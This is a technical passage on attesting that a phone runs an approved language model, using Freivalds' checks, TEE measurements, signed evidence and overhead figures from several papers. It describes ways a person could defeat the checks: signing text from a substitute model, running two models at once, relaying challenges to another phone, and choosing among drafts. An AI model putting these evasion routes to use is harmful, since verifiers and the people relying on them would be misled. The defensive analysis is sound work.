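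The linear steps look easy to check. Freivalds' test with two secret vectors would take about 5.5 million multiplications per token, compared with 7.5 billion to compute the products. The precomputed vectors would take about 10 MB, which fits in a 512 MB pKVM enclave and might fit in TrustZone's larger memories. The accelerator's outputs come to about 6 MB per token, less than 0.1% of the size of the weights that the phone has to read anyway.

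Because a phone has shared memory, this data would not have to cross a PCIe link. But the enclave would still have to copy the outputs into private memory before testing them, just as AttestLLM copies layers before testing those.

The enclave could probably compute attention itself in a short chat. At 1,000 tokens, the KV cache takes up 131 MB, and reading it once per token adds less than 2% to the memory traffic. At 4,000 tokens, the cache reaches 524 MB and no longer fits in the enclave. VeriAttn would not solve this as it stands, because its enclave also keeps the whole cache.

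Long prompts are harder to check. The outputs for a 512-token prompt total about 2.8 GB, so the enclave would have to process them in pieces. Moving that data across the memory bus three times would take about 0.15 seconds at 57 GB per second, not counting computation time.

Merbaum and colleagues provide some evidence that a weak processor can keep up with inference. In their tests, a laptop with eight processor cores and no separate GPU verified a remote server running the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second. The laptop did the nonlinear steps itself, including attention. However, it had 30 GB of memory and did not also have to run the model, whereas on a phone the checker would compete with the inference program for processor time.

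Merbaum and colleagues also let the client choose between checking every token before displaying it and checking the whole answer at the end. Checking at the end is faster because the client can check many products together, but the user may read a wrong answer before the check fails.

The NPU's arithmetic may be a bigger obstacle than speed. An NPU that adds up 8-bit products as whole numbers suits Freivalds' test. But many 4-bit models multiply small groups of weights by separate floating-point scales, and NPU software may round the sums before returning them. The vendor would need either access to the exact sums or a tolerance in the test.

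A phone also gains less from handing work to a faster processor, because an NPU barely speeds up decoding. The main benefit during decoding would be keeping several gigabytes of weights in the REE, with only the much smaller test vectors needed in the enclave.

TZ-LLM and FlexServe avoid these checks by protecting the NPU from hostile software, but they would not detect the NPU's own errors. Freivalds' test would probably have caught the failure that Cai and colleagues found, if the bad memory reads affected a matrix product.

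Checking the computation also prevents an attacker from giving the enclave a clean model to test while a different one generates the answer, unless the attacker runs both models on the user's prompt. The REE could then pass the authorised model's results to the enclave and display the other model's answer. Every product the enclave tested would be correct, but running two models would take more memory and roughly halve the decoding speed.

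## What does it cost to convince a remote party?

Suppose an insurance company's staff summarise accident reports with a model on their phones, and the company's server should accept only summaries from the approved model. The server can't inspect the phone or see the result of a local check, so it needs signed evidence. Signing takes much less time than generating an answer, but measuring the model takes much longer than signing. What the signature proves depends on where the model runs.

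### One exchange, step by step

1. The server sends the phone a new nonce, the random number that prevents replay.
2. The enclave measures the model and hashes the prompt and the answer.
3. The enclave signs these results together with the nonce, using a key that software outside it can't read.
4. The phone sends the signature with a chain of certificates. Each certificate vouches for the next key in the chain, starting from a root key that the server already trusts.
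5. The server checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with its list of approved versions.
6. It accepts the summary, rejects it or asks for another check.

The evidence has this form, with a hash standing for each item except the nonce:

evidence = Sign(enclave code, model, prompt, answer, nonce)

The server has to check the certificates because anyone could generate a key and sign with it. It also has to check the hash of the enclave's code, because a genuine enclave running an attacker's program could sign a false hash of the model.

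The server needs the answer but not the prompt, which may be private. Hashing a short prompt isn't enough to hide it, because the server could hash likely prompts until one matched. Adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this.

### How an Android phone proves what its enclave runs

The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* describes how a protected virtual machine proves to a third party that its firmware, operating system and other software are valid and unaltered, and that it runs on a device trusted by the Remote Key Provisioning (RKP) backend, a service run by a company such as Google. The document gives machine-learning models as an example of software that needs this protection.

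The proof relies on a chain of measurements from the chip's read-only memory to the program inside the virtual machine. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022) explain that the phone computes each virtual machine's secret key from such measurements and a secret unique to the device. Altered software therefore gets a different key, and Android never has access to the correct one. According to AOSP Books' *Virtualization*, unprotected virtual machines can't use remote attestation, and protected ones use it through a separate RKP virtual machine.

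These measurements cover the enclave's software, not a model that runs in the REE. Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture has a similar limit. Its initial measurement records a virtual machine's configuration and starting memory (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025, *CAEC*), so it would not cover a model loaded later. The program in the enclave has to measure the model and add the result to the signed evidence. AttestLLM's checker already runs in a pKVM enclave and could report its results this way.

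### Attest the key once, then sign each answer

The enclave can create a signing key when it starts and have the hardware attest that key once, which avoids a slow hardware attestation for every answer. The enclave then signs each answer with the key. The server checks the hardware's attestation of the key and the signature on the answer.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, compared the two methods on a server with an Intel SGX enclave. They used small models that classify census records, film reviews and photographs of faces. This table gives the overheads recalculated from their timings:

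| Model | Inference alone | Hardware attestation each time | Attested signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, small | 0.75 ms | 3,956% | 117% |
| Census, large | 7.87 ms | 369% | 83% |
| Film reviews, small | 54.17 ms | 55% | 20% |
| Film reviews, large | 101.05 ms | 44% | 17% |
| Faces, small | 229.39 ms | 40% | 30% |
| Faces, large | 352.29 ms | 36% | 29% |

The paper reports overheads of 39% to 3,955% for hardware attestation and 0.17% to 1.17% for the signing key. The second range should be 17% to 117%, because the paper labels ratios as percentages. For the small census model, the signing key method adds 0.88 ms to a baseline of 0.75 ms, a ratio of 1.17, or 117%.

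The percentages vary so much mainly because the models' running times differ. A hardware attestation took 23–32 ms regardless of the model, which is much longer than a 0.75 ms inference but short compared with the time it takes to generate a long reply.

At 13.2 tokens per second, a 66-token reply takes five seconds. A 32 ms attestation would add 0.64% to that, and a 5 ms signature would add 0.1%. A phone may sign more slowly than a server, but even a 50 ms signature would add only 1%.

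These figures exclude the time to measure the model. Duddu and colleagues rehashed the model for every inference. For the large face model, which is 59 MB, this took 97 ms and accounted for most of the overhead that remained when they used the signing key. At the same speed, hashing an 8 GB language model would take about 13 seconds, so the five-second reply would take 18 seconds.

### Hash the weights once

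Duddu and He avoid this repetition in their trusted model environment, which runs language models of seven to nine billion parameters inside a server's TEE. It hashes the weights once at startup, which takes 58–65 seconds, and includes the stored hash in the evidence for each later answer. In a task where several people asked questions about one private document, hardware attestation then added 0.07–0.13% overhead. An attested signing key reduced this to 0.003–0.005%.

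The percentages are so low partly because a second model also spends 8.6 seconds checking each answer for leaked secrets. The startup hash is slow, and a phone could probably do better, since four phone cores should hash 8 GB in about a second.

The stored hash remains valid because the weights stay in protected memory. On a phone that keeps its model in the REE, the weights could change after they were hashed, and later answers could carry the hash of weights no longer in use. Hashing once therefore suits systems that run the whole model inside the TEE, such as TZ-LLM and FlexServe, but not AttestLLM.

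### Evidence for a whole conversation

An answer depends on more than the model's weights, so *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also includes the tokenizer in its evidence. The tokenizer is the program that converts text into the numbers a model processes. If someone replaced it, intact weights would receive the wrong input. For a chat, the evidence also covers the earlier questions and answers, because they influence the next reply. The researchers used a server with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 GPU, and the GPU supplies its own attestation.

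They measured a single prompt and a session of 50 prompts:

| Model | One prompt, without and with evidence | Overhead | 50 prompts, without and with evidence | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s, 43.3 s | 198% | 227.0 s, 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s, 40.6 s | 84% | 471.2 s, 489.7 s | 3.9% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s, 29.9 s | 123% | 232.7 s, 249.4 s | 7.2% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages, such as 66% for Llama with one prompt, because they divide the extra time by the total time instead of by the time without evidence.

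Almost all the extra time went into hashing. For Llama, hashing took about 27 seconds with one prompt and 28 with fifty, while the attestations from the processor and GPU took less than a second in both cases. If the model had already been hashed at startup, producing evidence for the 50-prompt session could therefore have an overhead of about 0.4%.

The same system can also attest changes to a model, which would help a vendor that compresses a public model for phones. When Chantasantitam and colleagues quantised Llama-3.1-8B, producing evidence that linked the compressed weights to the original ones added 5% to a 13-minute job. The vendor only has to do this once per version. If a phone later signed an answer with the hash of the compressed model, a server could trace that answer back to the public original.

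### When there is no large TEE

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, produce signed results on a microcontroller with 64 KB of secure memory. Their 76 KB image-recognition model does not fit there, so it runs in ordinary memory under temporary protection:

1. Code in the secure world checks the hash of the model and the inference program, then locks the memory that holds them.
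2. For each inference, it turns off interrupts, unlocks that memory and starts the program in the normal world.
3. The program reads the sensor and runs the model. Because the chip has one core and interrupts are off, no other software can run and alter the weights.
4. The secure world locks the memory again and signs the output, together with a usage counter and the identities of the program and model.

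This method closes the gap between check and use without putting the inference program in the secure world, so the secure world needs 1,523 lines of code instead of 34,865. A phone could not use the method directly because it has several cores and can't turn off interrupts during an answer that takes 15 seconds. A hypervisor would have to keep the model's memory locked while other software ran.

Kiri and colleagues report an overhead of 0.83 ms on an inference of 1,161 ms, or 0.07%. They exclude the signature, which takes another 230 ms, because their baseline would also have to sign its results. Compared with a device that sends unsigned results, the overhead is about 20%.

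Signing would take less computation with a secret key shared by the device and the server, but anyone who can check evidence signed this way can also forge it. Kiri and colleagues suggest sharing the key only with the model's provider, so everyone else would have to ask the provider to check a result.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature proves only what the enclave was in a position to observe. The insurance company's server should therefore ask what the enclave did before it signed:

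| What the enclave did | What its signature can establish |
|---|---|
| Tested the watermark in a few layers | The layers it received carried the right mark at that moment |
| Hashed the whole model in the REE | The copy it received was unaltered at that moment |
| Checked the matrix products | The approved weights gave those results for the inputs tested |
| Ran the whole model on hashed weights | The approved model gave this answer to this prompt |

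With AttestLLM, the enclave does not monitor the model as it produces the summary. If the REE passed the enclave a finished text to sign, its report that the last check passed could be accurate even though another model had written the text. To rule this out, the company would need to run the model in the TEE or have the enclave check the computation. A stronger key or a newer nonce would not help.

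Evidence can also come from the wrong phone. An employee with an unapproved model could forward the server's challenge to a colleague's unmodified phone and return its signed reply. Kiri and colleagues guard against this by giving each device its own key. The company would likewise have to record which key belongs to which phone, but servers could then use the key to track the phone.

### Fresh evidence, withdrawn keys and no connection

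Attesting a key once doesn't prove that later answers are fresh, so each one needs its own nonce or a counter that only goes up. For a model in the REE, the evidence should also include the time of the last successful check, because a new signature may cover the result of an old check.

A phone could also generate twenty summaries and submit only the most convenient one. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest nonces that expire, which limit the time for such selection, or evidence that covers the whole session and shows the earlier attempts. A server could also issue a single-use nonce for each report, but the phone could still discard unwanted drafts before replying.

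Several answers can share one signature. Duddu and He hash each person's request and answer, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, and have the hardware attest only the root. With four answers, each person needs just two other hashes to confirm that theirs is in the tree. On a phone, this would save a few milliseconds per reply, but no evidence would be available until the batch was complete. Signing ten inferences together would save more on Kiri and colleagues' microcontroller, reducing the signature's share from 20% to about 2%.

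An attacker who extracts an attestation key can sign anything, so the server has to check whether the key has been revoked. A server that verified the enclave's key months ago and stored the result could keep accepting forged answers. Short-lived certificates limit this risk, but the phone has to renew them more often. Withdrawing a faulty model is simpler, because the server only has to remove the model's hash from the approved list.

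A phone without a connection can still sign answers, but it can't receive a new nonce. The server could issue several nonces in advance, each valid for a day, and check the evidence when the phone reconnects. An employee could use the approved model all day in a place with no signal, and the company would find out that evening whether to accept the summaries. Anyone who acted on a summary before then would have relied only on the phone's local check.
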